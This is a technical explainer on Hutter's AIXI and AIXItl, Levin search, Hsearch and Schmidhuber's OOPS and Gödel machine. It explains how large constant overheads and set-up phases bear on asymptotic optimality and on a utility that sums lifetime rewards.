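# AIXI as the first program of a self-improving machine: asymptotic optimality, constant costs and utility

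## Background: agents, utility, AIXI and O-notation

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in a world it knows nothing about at the start. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl. It performs as well as any rival that can prove its own worth within fixed limits on program length and computing time, apart from overhead that does not grow with time. Part of this overhead is a fixed but enormous period of computation before the first action. If a machine running AIXItl could earn a reward each time it pressed a lever, it would earn nothing during that period and only then reach the guaranteed performance. This delay raises the question of whether such a machine is optimal.

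O-notation, the usual way of comparing algorithms, ignores constant overhead. But as Jürgen Schmidhuber observed in *Gödel Machines* (2003), that overhead counts in full in a utility function that adds up the machine's rewards over its life. This matters for his Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its utility, because AIXItl is one of the programs it could start from.

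Ray Solomonoff developed a universal method of prediction in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin published a universal method of search in 1973. In 2000, Hutter combined Solomonoff's prediction with decision theory to form AIXI. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) described a general problem solver later called Hsearch, and Hutter's book on AIXI followed in 2005. Schmidhuber, who worked at the same Swiss institute, IDSIA, released the first version of his Gödel machine paper in September 2003, a fifth in December 2006, and a journal article in 2009. New work in the field still starts from AIXI, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines its agent by contrast with it.

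### Actions, rewards and value

In each cycle k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment then returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment is a rule, possibly a random one, that gives the next observation and reward for every history and action.

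Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and observations and that rewards lie between zero and some maximum. He assumes very little else, so the environment's response may depend on the whole past, and situations need not recur. He has in mind something like an agent with a video camera, which is unlikely to see the same image twice.

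The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on:

V = expected value of rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ, given the history so far,

where m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The sum matters. Hutter's example is a long series of chess games in which the only reward comes at the end of each game won. An agent that maximises just the next reward would play very bad chess.

### Lifetime, discounting and horizon

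If m is known, the sum above is enough. Often it is not, and a common remedy is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward i cycles ahead by γⁱ, for some γ between 0 and 1. γ can be read as the probability of surviving each cycle. Kim and Lee multiply the discounted sum by (1 − γ), so that values stay between 0 and 1 when the rewards do. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of cycles H such that everything after H contributes at most some small amount η, which for geometric discounting means γᴴ ≤ η. The choice of γ therefore limits how long a preparation can be worthwhile. With η = 0.01, H is 459 cycles for γ = 0.99 and about 4.6 million for γ = 0.999999.

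Other discounts let the horizon grow with the agent's age. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses one that gives cycle k the weight 1/(k(k+1)). At time t, the next t cycles then carry exactly half of the remaining weight, so an agent twice as old looks twice as far ahead. A finite lifetime can also be written as a discount, with weight 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards.

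Without a horizon, an agent can postpone its reward forever. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn l days of holiday by first working √l days in a row. With a life of 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. With an unlimited life, working a little longer first is always better, so the agent never rests and its total reward is zero. The finite case shows that the best plan can begin with a stretch without reward. Whether preparation is sensible depends on how long it takes, what it gains and how much life is left.

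### A utility function that counts computing time

Schmidhuber writes the goal of his machine as

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the present state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, T the end of the machine's life and E an expectation over whatever the machine does not know about how the environment reacts. T itself need not be known in advance. The formula has no discount factor, and it looks almost the same as Hutter's value.

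Hutter and Schmidhuber measure time differently, though. Hutter counts cycles of interaction, and a cycle lasts as long as the agent needs to choose its action. Schmidhuber counts hardware steps, so the machine may miss rewards while it computes. Computation time can therefore lower Schmidhuber's utility u, but it doesn't affect Hutter's value.

### From programs to AIXI

If the agent knew its environment, it could choose the best action by looking ahead. For each possible action, it would average over the environment's possible responses, assume it takes the best action after each response, average again, and so on until the end of its lifetime. The calculation is straightforward in principle but far too long to carry out.

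AIXI lacks that knowledge, so it uses programs as hypotheses about its environment. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, written as a string of bits. Every environment with computable rules corresponds to some program q that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. A list of all programs therefore includes every computable environment.

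Each program q receives the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. This is the chance of writing q by tossing a coin for each bit. Every additional bit halves the weight, so simple worlds start with more weight than complicated ones. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million ones has low complexity, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself.

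As the history grows, more and more programs contradict it and fall away. The mixture ξ is what the weighted programs jointly predict:

ξ(observations and rewards, given actions) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all q that answer these actions in exactly this way.

AIXI then looks ahead just as an informed agent would, with ξ in place of the true environment. It takes the next action of the policy p that maximises

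sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q) over all q consistent with the history,

where V(p, q) is the reward that p would collect in world q from now until the end of life.

In a toy case, only two programs survive, one of 12 bits and one of 15, so the shorter has eight times the weight of the longer. Going left earns 10 in the shorter program's world and 0 in the longer program's world, while going right earns 2 and 100 respectively. Left scores 8 × 10 = 80 and right scores 8 × 2 + 100 = 116. AIXI therefore goes right, although it assigns a higher probability to the world where left is better. AIXI has no separate learning rule and learns only by eliminating programs that don't match its observations.

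AIXI is optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. Hutter treated this as a minor detail, but later results, reviewed in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), show that under some choices of weights AIXI never comes to act optimally. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward sum with other utility functions and finds that an optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to it.

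### Why no computer can run AIXI

Some programs print their next observation immediately, some after a very long time, and some never, and no algorithm can tell in general which ones never will. We can therefore approximate ξ from below by adding weight as more programs produce their output, but we never know how much weight is still missing. For the same reason, we can find shorter and shorter programs for a string but cannot in general confirm that we have found the shortest.

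In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI as usually defined is not even limit computable. Some incomputable quantities are limit computable, meaning that a program can issue a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if nobody knows when the guesses are close. AIXI fails to be limit computable because two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting such a tie is too hard. An infinite horizon adds another obstacle because the standard formula for value conditions on the environment producing output forever. Leike and Hutter change the formula and accept actions within a small ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, but there is still no way to tell when its guesses have converged.

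The algorithms that can be run avoid this problem by requiring proofs. A formal proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. A program can generate all such lists in order of length and check each one mechanically. Proofs are needed because no test can cover infinitely many inputs and, as Schmidhuber remarks, testing a policy over a whole lifetime leaves no time to use the result. AIXItl spends most of its preparation time searching for proofs.

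### O-notation

O-notation describes how a running time grows, up to a constant factor. A running time f(n), where n is usually the size of the input, is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c · g(n) for every n above n₀.

Suppose an algorithm takes 10³⁰ + 3n steps. Once n exceeds 10³⁰, this is at most 4n, so the algorithm is O(n), or linear. At a billion steps per second, the constant part alone takes about 3 × 10¹³ years, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Even for an input of size 10¹⁵, far larger than most, the 3n term makes up only about three parts in 10¹⁵ of the total. An algorithm that takes n² steps has a worse order of growth but is faster on every input up to a size of about 10¹⁵.

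O-notation is designed to compare growth, so a constant of any size is O(1). Hutter warns that the notation can be "severely misleading" and gives the example 10⁴² = O(1). He also cites a method for multiplying n × n matrices in about n^2.81 steps, which is asymptotically faster than the schoolbook n³ method. According to Hutter in 2002, people did not use it because its constant was so large that the cubic method was faster at every practical size.

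### Two meanings of "asymptotically optimal"

The literature uses "asymptotically optimal" for two quite different properties. One is runtime optimality, which an algorithm has when its running time, measured in computing steps, has the best possible order of growth. Schmidhuber means this kind of optimality when he describes AIXItl and Hsearch as asymptotically optimal.

Value optimality is a property of a policy and is measured in reward. Lattimore and Hutter define a strong and a weak form. Let V* be the best value attainable from the present history, and V the policy's value from that history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V tends to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over all cycles so far tends to zero in every such environment, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare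 enough.

Both forms compare values from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that falls into a trap, where it can no longer reach its earlier, higher rewards, meets the criterion from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it unavoidable in environments that contain traps. Neither form accounts for computing time, so an agent could be value optimal while needing unlimited computation for each action. Conversely, an algorithm can have the best possible running time without learning anything.

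These guarantees leave out different kinds of constants. Levin's search multiplies the running time by a constant factor. It gives a program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computer, so a solution 100 bits long may take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as long as it would alone. Hsearch reduces the factor to 5 but adds a set-up time, spent mostly on proofs, and AIXItl has a set-up time too. The difference matters a lot for a machine with a finite life, because the factor applies to every problem it solves, while the set-up happens only once but may take longer than the machine lasts.

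The number of mistakes made while learning is another kind of constant. In Hutter's example, only one of N possible outputs earns a reward. An agent with no prior hint can only try them in some order, and in the worst case it fails N − 1 times before finding the right one. For a 30-bit code, that is more than a billion failures. A faster computer does not help, because these are cycles of interaction, not steps of computation. Since the number of failures is finite, the average loss per cycle still goes to zero and value optimality still holds, but the sum of rewards up to T never recovers what was lost in those cycles. Counting mistakes can also understate the loss, since a single mistake that leads into a trap may eliminate all future reward.

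## Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search and Hsearch are general methods for solving problems as fast as the best program would. Neither learns about an environment, so all their overhead is computing time, and its sources are fairly easy to trace. Levin search tries programs and checks their answers, while Hsearch looks for proofs about programs.

### Levin search

Levin search applies to problems where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Given a function g that a computer can evaluate quickly and a target x, the task is to find some y with g(y) = x. Factoring a number x, for instance, means finding two smaller numbers whose product is x. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, treats the search for mathematical proofs as a problem of this kind.

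Levin search looks for a y with g(y) = x by running all programs in parallel. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets the share 2^(−l(p)) of the computer's time. The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Whenever a program prints some y, the search computes g(y) and stops if the result is x. This check is necessary because many programs immediately print a wrong answer.

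Suppose that p finds a correct answer, and that running p and checking its answer take t⁺(x) steps together. After T steps of the whole search, p has received 2^(−l(p)) · T of them. It is therefore finished when T = 2^(l(p)) · t⁺(x). Another program may succeed earlier, but the search never takes longer than this, so

time of Levin search ≤ 2^(l(p)) · t⁺(x).

The bound holds for every p that solves the problem, including programs that nobody has thought of. It depends on both the program's length and its running time. Finding a solution through a 20-bit program that runs for a billion steps takes about 10¹⁵ steps of search, while a 50-bit program that runs for only a thousand steps takes about 10¹⁸. The short, slow program usually gives the lower bound on small inputs. The faster program eventually gives the lower bound as the inputs grow, because the factor 2^(l(p)) stays the same.

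A computer with one processor can imitate the parallel search in rounds. In a round with time limit T, it runs each program of up to log₂ T bits for T · 2^(−l(p)) steps, then doubles T and starts again. All rounds together take less than twice as long as the last one. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) repeats Solomonoff's proof that searching in rounds raises the factor to 2^(l(p)+1). The proof assumes that the last time limit is exactly large enough for p. At worst, the limit is nearly twice as large as necessary, which adds one more factor of 2.

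Hutter also describes a simpler variant, due to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, that numbers the programs and runs them one step at a time in the order

1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 …

Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on. Program 3 runs at steps 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36, so if it needs five steps to find and check its answer, the search ends at step 36 at the latest. In general, program k first runs at step 2^(k−1) and then at every 2^k-th step after that. The n-th step of program k is therefore step 2^k · n − 2^(k−1) of the search, which is slightly below Hutter's bound of 2^k · n + 2^(k−1).

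The factor now depends on a program's place in the list, which makes it far larger. There are about a million strings of up to 19 bits, so a 20-bit program could be number one million and have a factor of 2^1,000,000, compared with 2²⁰ in ordinary Levin search. Yet Hutter points out that the simple variant has the same order of growth. Ordinary Levin search is itself a program in the list, at some number s. The simple variant gives it every 2^s-th step, so it is at most 2^s times slower. If s were only 1,000, this constant would be about 10³⁰¹.

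### Must the factor be large?

Levin describes his search using a complexity measure called Kt. The Kt of an answer is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ T over all programs p that produce it, where T is the time for producing and checking it. In time 2^k the search covers all answers whose Kt is at most k. Kt therefore measures the difficulty of a single problem, such as finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas the usual measures apply only to families of problems. The search can find a long proof with a simple pattern before a short proof without one.

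Levin points out that every wasted bit doubles the search time, so if a programming language needs 30 bits more than necessary to express a solution, the search takes a billion times longer. But he doesn't think the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people can prove theorems, which he takes as a sign that brains contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He admits that this is "just a feeling". He also poses the formal question of whether problems such as colouring a graph with three colours have an algorithm that no other can beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite subset of the inputs, and he describes this question as open.

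Mathematicians don't start from nothing, which weakens the argument from brains. Levin notes that proofs like that of Fermat's theorem are the work of many people drawing on a huge literature. He replies, correctly, that computers can search the same literature, but plain Levin search makes no use of it. Solomonoff's 1985 remedy, which Chedid thinks deserves more attention, is to build new programs out of references to solutions of earlier problems. A reference is much shorter than the solution it stands for, and every bit saved halves the search time.

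### Bias-optimality

Schmidhuber turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it. He began by generalising Levin's time shares. Let P be any probability distribution over candidate programs, chosen before the search begins. P is the searcher's bias, and 2^(−l(p)) is only one possible choice. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, calls a search n-bias-optimal if, for every total search time T, it solves any problem that has a solution p which takes no more than

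P(p) · T / n

steps to create, run and test. For n = 1 the search is simply bias-optimal. If n is 8 and a solution with probability 1/1,000 takes 50 steps, the search needs at most 400,000 steps.

The definition also covers searches with very few candidates. Schmidhuber's example is a programmer who can't decide between depth-first and breadth-first search of a tree of possibilities. Breadth-first search is often preferable, but it may need so much memory that data has to move to disk, which can slow it down by a factor of 10,000. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. The factor in Levin search is so large because the search divides its time among all programs. Bias-optimality guarantees that no time is wasted relative to P, but not that P is a good choice.

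### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) works through a sequence of tasks and stores each successful program permanently. Later programs can call the stored code, or copy and edit it. For each new task, OOPS spends half of its search time on the most recent successful program and its continuations. It tests these only on the new task, because the stored part already solves the earlier ones and can no longer change. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which must solve all the tasks so far.

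OOPS builds programs one instruction at a time and runs each partial program as soon as it exists. An early instruction can therefore change the probabilities of later ones, in effect rewriting the search while it runs. Ignoring hardware overhead, OOPS is 8-bias-optimal because it loses three factors of 2: one from dividing the time between old and fresh programs, one from doubling the time limit each round, and one from restoring the memory after each test.

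Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, n disks of different sizes start on one of three pegs, and the player moves them one at a time to another peg without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a very short recursive program can generate it. The search started with 73 instructions, most of them useless for the puzzle, and ran on an ordinary 1.5 GHz computer at one to two million steps per second.

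Without training, OOPS did not solve Hanoi for more than three disks in a week. Schmidhuber therefore put 30 easier tasks first, where the n-th was to write n ones followed by n twos. OOPS solved the first five by repeatedly extending one clumsy program. At the sixth, after about 0.3 days, it found a recursive program of five instructions that works for every n, and the remaining 24 tasks took about 20 milliseconds. About three days into the run, it found a program of ten instructions that solved Hanoi for three disks and also works for any other number. After four days it had solved all the tasks up to 30 disks and tested about 94 billion program prefixes. According to Schmidhuber, other planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks.

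The stored program for ones and twos made the recursive solution much easier to find. The first three of the ten instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in that program, and the other seven use some of those instructions to build the solution. The probability of all ten was 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Without the earlier program, the seven that solve the puzzle would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, about two thousand times lower. In terms of Levin search, the stored code shortened the program from 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber estimates that it made the search about 1,000 times faster, so that it took a few days instead of several years.

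So a factor of about 10¹⁰ is bearable for a program this short, but Schmidhuber did much to make it short. He supplied an instruction for moving a disk, raised the initial probabilities of instructions likely to be useful for the puzzle, and chose the training tasks. OOPS does not invent easier tasks, and working through a badly chosen sequence can take longer than attempting the final task directly. It also has to undo the effects of every program it tests, so its guarantee does not extend to a robot in a world that can't be reset.

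Faster hardware gives limited help. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer running OOPS, with the mass of the sun and working at the physical limits of computation, might take one minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. Programs of 300 bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

### Hsearch: proofs in place of checks

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. He knew of no way to check a product faster than the best known multiplication method, and Levin search would have to do a huge number of such checks. He also says that reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, doesn't fit Levin's form.

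Hsearch does not need to check answers. It starts from a program p* that solves the problem slowly, or from a formal specification of the function to compute. It looks for a faster program p together with a proof that p always gives the same result as p*. The proof must also show that p takes at most t_p(x) steps on any input x, where t_p is itself a program that computes this bound. Hsearch runs three processes in parallel.

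- Process A has 10 per cent of the computing time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some p is equivalent to p* and has time bound t_p, process A adds the pair (p, t_p) to a list.
- Process B also has 10 per cent. It evaluates the time bounds on the list for the actual input x, all in parallel, with a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) for each pair. It keeps track of the smallest bound found so far and the program it belongs to.
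- Process C has the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the smallest known bound for 1 step, then from the start again for 2 steps, then for 4, 8 and so on, and switches to a better program at the next restart if process B has found one. When a program halts, process C prints the result and stops everything.

The frequent restarts prevent a slow program from occupying the machine after a fast one has been found. Process B is a form of Levin search, but it searches through time bounds, which are often very quick to compute. Only one program at a time uses most of the machine's time.

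### Deriving the bound

Take any program p with a provable time bound t_p, and let l(proof) be the length in bits of the proof.

Process A has to get through fewer than 2^(l(proof)+1) candidate proofs before it has dealt with this one. Checking a candidate takes O(l(proof)²) steps. Since process A has a tenth of the machine, the pair (p, t_p) is on the list after a time of at most

T_A = 10 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²).

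Process B then needs to compute t_p(x). Writing time_tp(x) for the number of steps this takes, and allowing for the share of the pair, it is finished by

T_B = T_A + 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_tp(x).

From then on, process C has a program whose bound is at most t_p(x). If the run under way at time T_B is already so long that it or the next run produces the answer, the whole computation takes at most 4 · T_B. Otherwise, process C has to continue until its runs are long enough. Because the runs double in length, the first one that is long enough has at most 2 · t_p(x) steps, and all runs up to and including it have at most 4 · t_p(x) steps in total. With 80 per cent of the machine's time, process C completes them in at most 5 · t_p(x).

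Adding the two cases gives Hutter's theorem:

time of Hsearch ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p.

The additive constant c_p is 4 · T_A = 40 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²). The factor d_p comes from process B and equals 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)).

Neither constant depends on x. The exponential factor from Levin search remains, but it now multiplies the time to evaluate a bound and the time to check a proof instead of the running time of p.

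This depends on a bound that is quick to compute. For some programs, such as exact solvers for the travelling salesman problem, nobody knows one. Hsearch can then use the running time of p as the bound, which it finds by running p and counting the steps. This makes time_tp(x) about as large as that running time, so the factor rises from 5 to 5 + d_p, which is as bad as in Levin search.

### How large the constants are

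Suppose the proof is 100 bits long and the constant hidden in O(l(proof)²) is 1. Then

c_p = 40 · 2¹⁰¹ · 100² ≈ 10³⁶ steps.

At a billion steps per second, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ years, more than two billion times the age of the universe. Yet 100 bits is less than 13 letters of ordinary text take up. A real proof that a program is correct would be far longer, and each additional bit doubles the time.

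Suppose, for example, that an algorithm could multiply n × n matrices in n² log n steps and that a 100-bit proof of this existed. Whether there is such an algorithm is unknown. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps. Hsearch is guaranteed to be faster only once 2n³ exceeds 10³⁶ (the other two terms in its time bound are too small to matter here). This happens at roughly 8 × 10¹¹ rows, when each matrix has more than 6 × 10²³ entries.

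For smaller matrices, Hsearch can print the product without first spending 10³⁶ steps, because process C starts by running p*. If p* is the schoolbook program, it will normally finish long before process A finds anything useful, slowed only by a small constant factor. This isn't certain, because the first program with a proven bound replaces p*, however slow that program is. If p* is only a specification, process C has nothing to run until process A finds a first proof.

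Hutter calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous" and suggests reading his paper as another warning about O-notation. He ends the paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs will typically lead to programs that are slow at practical sizes. He writes that Levin search, fast matrix multiplication and his own algorithm all seem to suggest it will, though the reason may be "our inability to do better". To show that constant factors matter, Schmidhuber points out that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre dash loses by only a constant factor. He adds that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe. With the formula above, c_p passes 2⁵⁰⁰ at a proof length of about 476 bits, or 60 bytes.

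Hutter hopes that better theorem provers could make the constants smaller, which is reasonable because process A tries proofs blindly. More speculatively, he mentions special proof formats that can be checked exponentially faster under certain circumstances, and says that they would reduce the constants to their logarithms. It is hard to see how faster checking alone could do this, because checking contributes only the factor l(proof)², while the factor 2^(l(proof)+1) comes from the number of candidate proofs.

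### Blum's speed-up theorem

Hutter's result seems to contradict a theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967. Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs, so it seems that no algorithm could come within a constant factor of every other program that solves it.

Hsearch avoids the contradiction because its speed guarantee covers only programs with a correctness proof. By Blum's theorem, some program q solves such a problem faster than Hsearch, by more than any constant factor. If q had a correctness proof, Hsearch could use the running time of q as a time bound and would be at most 5 + d_q times slower, apart from the additive constant. So q has no correctness proof, and a proof search can't find it. Hutter considers the restriction mild for ordinary problems, since people usually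 prove that their algorithms work.

Hsearch has no correctness proof of the required kind either, so it can never put itself on its own list. Its answers are right only if the formal system never proves a false equivalence, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Peter van Emde Boas pointed this out to Hutter. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000) had described a program built from Hsearch as "provably equivalent" to the original, and the 2002 version removed "provably".

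A fast algorithm need not be a long one. Blum's ever faster programs also become ever longer, but if Hsearch starts from the shortest program provably equivalent to p*, the result is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program and satisfies the same kind of time bound. Among provable programs, longer ones can save a fixed number of steps but never improve the order of growth.

### Different statements of the factor

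Hutter's report of December 2000 gives the factor as 5. The 2002 paper adds that it can be reduced to 4 + ε, for any small ε above zero, by giving process C more of the machine. The constants c_p and d_p then grow in proportion to 1/ε. Hutter writes there that he could not reduce the factor further. In the OOPS paper, Schmidhuber says that 1 + ε is possible and cites a personal communication from Hutter in 2002. His *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) states 1 + ε without qualification. Neither paper by Schmidhuber gives a proof.

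An improvement on 4 is at least plausible, because the published count includes the full length of the last run of process C, although the program halts after at most t_p(x) steps. Counting only those steps gives 3 in place of 4. Which figure is right makes little difference to the size of the overhead, since all versions keep the additive constant.

Chedid claims to have removed this constant. His algorithm applies the rounds of Levin search to proofs. In a round with time limit T, it reads part of every proof of up to log₂ T bits, evaluates any time bounds it finds, and runs the program with the smallest bound for T steps. He derives a total running time of O(l(proof)²) · t_p(x), with no additive term. But the derivation assumes that the last limit T is no greater than t_p(x). The algorithm can't finish reading a 100-bit proof until T reaches 100 · 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³², however small the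 input is. On any input where p takes fewer steps than that, the assumption can fail, and the time needed to reach the proof adds a constant to the running time, as before. The claim holds for very large inputs, but the factor of l(proof)² is 10,000 for a 100-bit proof, compared with 5 for Hutter's algorithm.

### Using Hsearch repeatedly

A machine that solves the same kind of problem many times can avoid repeating some of the work. Process A doesn't depend on the input, so Hutter lets it keep its list between calls and continue where it stopped. The constant c_p then adds to the running time only on the first call. AIXItl also searches for proofs only once, but before its first action.

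The term with d_p is different because process B must re-evaluate the time bounds for every new input. Suppose that the n² log n program and its time bound together take up only 30 bits, and that the bound takes (log₂ n)² steps to compute. With the proof already on the list, the guaranteed running time of Hsearch falls below that of the schoolbook method at about 16,000 rows, or at about 24 million rows if the program and bound take up 60 bits.

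## AIXItl and its set-up phase

Hsearch needs a formal statement of the problem, and an agent in an unknown world doesn't have one. AIXItl also searches for proofs about programs, but its programs are policies and the proofs are about their expected reward.

Hutter assumes that some program of reasonable length behaves intelligently while using a reasonable amount of computing time per cycle, and he regards this assumption as the basis of all AI research. Suppose the program is l bits long and takes t steps per cycle. Hutter wants an agent that does at least as well as this program, although nobody knows which program it is. Ideally, the agent would also need only t steps per cycle, but he doubts that such an agent exists. He therefore accepts c · t steps, where the constant c is about 2^l because the agent has to try every program of up to l bits.

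### A mixture of small, fast worlds

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to restrict its mixture from all programs to those of at most l bits that compute each prediction within t steps. The agent weights them by length as before and plans ahead by brute force.

Let |Y| be the number of possible actions, |X| the number of possible responses and h the horizon in cycles. There are |Y|^h · |X|^h possible sequences of actions and responses, and up to 2^l environments to consult about each of them. Hutter arrives at

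time per cycle = O(|Y|^h · |X|^h · 2^l · t).

An agent that knew the true environment and planned in the same way would need at least |Y|^h · |X|^h · t steps. Not knowing the environment therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 2^l, which is the kind of result Hutter was looking for.

The comparison covers only brute-force planners. In Hutter's chess example, the mixture agent, given 2^l · t steps, is superior to any brute-force minimax player that has t steps. A minimax player searches all continuations, assuming that both sides always choose their best move. With 30 possible moves in every position, a player with time for a billion positions can look three moves ahead for each side, while looking 40 moves ahead would require about 10¹¹⁸ sequences. Hutter calls such a player "very poor", so an agent that merely outperforms it is of no practical use, even if the factor 2^l did not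 matter.

Limiting the environments is also a problem. Many prediction and classification tasks have rules that are quick to compute, but a chess opponent may itself be a complicated program, and Hutter mentions the chemistry of biomolecules as another difficult case. Finally, the agents in this comparison restart their calculations in every cycle, and Hutter thinks that probably no practically interesting system works like that.

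### Programs that rate themselves

AIXItl limits the policies but not the environments. Any program of at most l bits that runs for at most t steps per cycle is a candidate, whatever method it uses. For example, a chess program may skip hopeless continuations or keep intermediate results from one cycle to the next. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the candidates and carries out the action of the best one.

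The natural measure of a candidate program p is V(p), the weighted sum of rewards that AIXI maximises. No program can compute V(p), so Hutter requires each candidate to supply an estimate. In cycle k, each candidate outputs an action and a number wₖ, its claimed reward, and AIXItl takes the action of the candidate with the highest wₖ.

Without some control over the claims, this would fail at once. A tiny program that always presses the same button and prints an enormous number would win every cycle. Comparing its claims with the rewards that follow would not be a reliable check, because V(p) is an average over many possible worlds and extends to the end of the agent's life. Hutter admits only programs with a proof of the statement VA(p), short for "valid approximation":

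VA(p): in every cycle k and for every possible history, wₖ ≤ V(p).

In Hutter's words, p "never overrates itself". This statement also covers histories that will never occur, so the proof has to be about the program's code, and a record of past performance could not replace it.

Such a proof is possible even though nobody can compute V(p), because it needs only a lower bound. Lower bounds on V(p) are easy to find because rewards are never negative, so leaving a world out of the sum can't increase it. A candidate can add up the weighted rewards from a few worlds that match the history and ignore all the others, and the result can't exceed V(p).

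In the earlier toy case, going left scored 80, all from the 12-bit world. Going right scored 116, 16 from that world and 100 from the 15-bit one. A candidate that has time to find only the 12-bit world can validly report 80 for left or 16 for right, while one that finds both worlds can report 116 for right. AIXItl goes right if a candidate of the second kind is available, and otherwise it may well go left.

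Hutter uses the same idea to show that good candidates exist. A simple procedure can approximate the best attainable value from below. The program pᵢ runs this procedure for i steps, then prints the value and action found so far. VA(pᵢ) is provable for each i, and the printed values approach the best attainable value as i grows. Convergence may be slower in some cycles than in others, but AIXItl can switch to a different program in every cycle.

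A candidate can also check its own claims as it runs. It searches for a proof that its claim is valid for the current history, and prints 0 if it finds none. Since rewards are never negative, a claim of 0 is always valid. VA is then easy to prove for the program, because the proof only has to show that the program contains the check.

A candidate also does not have to simulate every world it counts. A world's weight depends on its shortest program, which may be extremely slow. Hutter compares this with the digits of π, which a short program can compute slowly and a longer one quickly. If a proof shows that a fast program predicts the same events as the short one, the candidate can run the fast program and still give the world its full weight. The mixture of small, fast worlds would leave out this world if its fast program had more than l bits.

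### The nine steps

AIXItl has three parameters: the limits l and t, and the maximum length l_P of a proof in bits. It carries out the first four steps once, before its first action:

1. Write down all binary strings of length l_P and check whether each is a proof in a fixed formal system. Whenever a string proves VA(p) for some program p, keep p.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Add a time limit to the others. If a program has not printed its claim and action after t steps in a cycle, stop it, set its claim to 0 and choose an arbitrary action for it.
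4. Set the cycle number k to 1.

The remaining steps recur in every cycle:

5. Run all the programs on the history so far, continuing each from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
6. Find the program with the highest claim.
7. Carry out its action.
8. Receive the next observation and reward.
9. Add 1 to k and return to step 5.

Steps 1 to 4 are the set-up phase, and step 1 takes up nearly all of it. None of these steps uses information about the environment, so a finished list of programs would work for every environment with the same actions, observations, rewards and horizon. One machine could therefore compute the list for many other machines.

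In step 5, the history contains the actions AIXItl took, which often differ from those a given candidate proposed. Each candidate therefore has to continue from situations it might never have entered on its own. Hutter keeps these candidates because a program that was wrong in early cycles may be the best one later.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter ranks programs by their claims. He calls p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if, in every cycle and for every history, p's claim is at least as high as that of p′. Many pairs of programs cannot be ranked this way because p's claim is higher for some histories and lower for others.

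His theorem concerns every program p that

- is at most l bits long,
- takes at most t steps per cycle, and
- has a proof of VA(p) of at most l_P bits.

AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every such p. Its computing times are

set-up = O(l_P² · 2^(l_P)), and each cycle = O(2^l · t).

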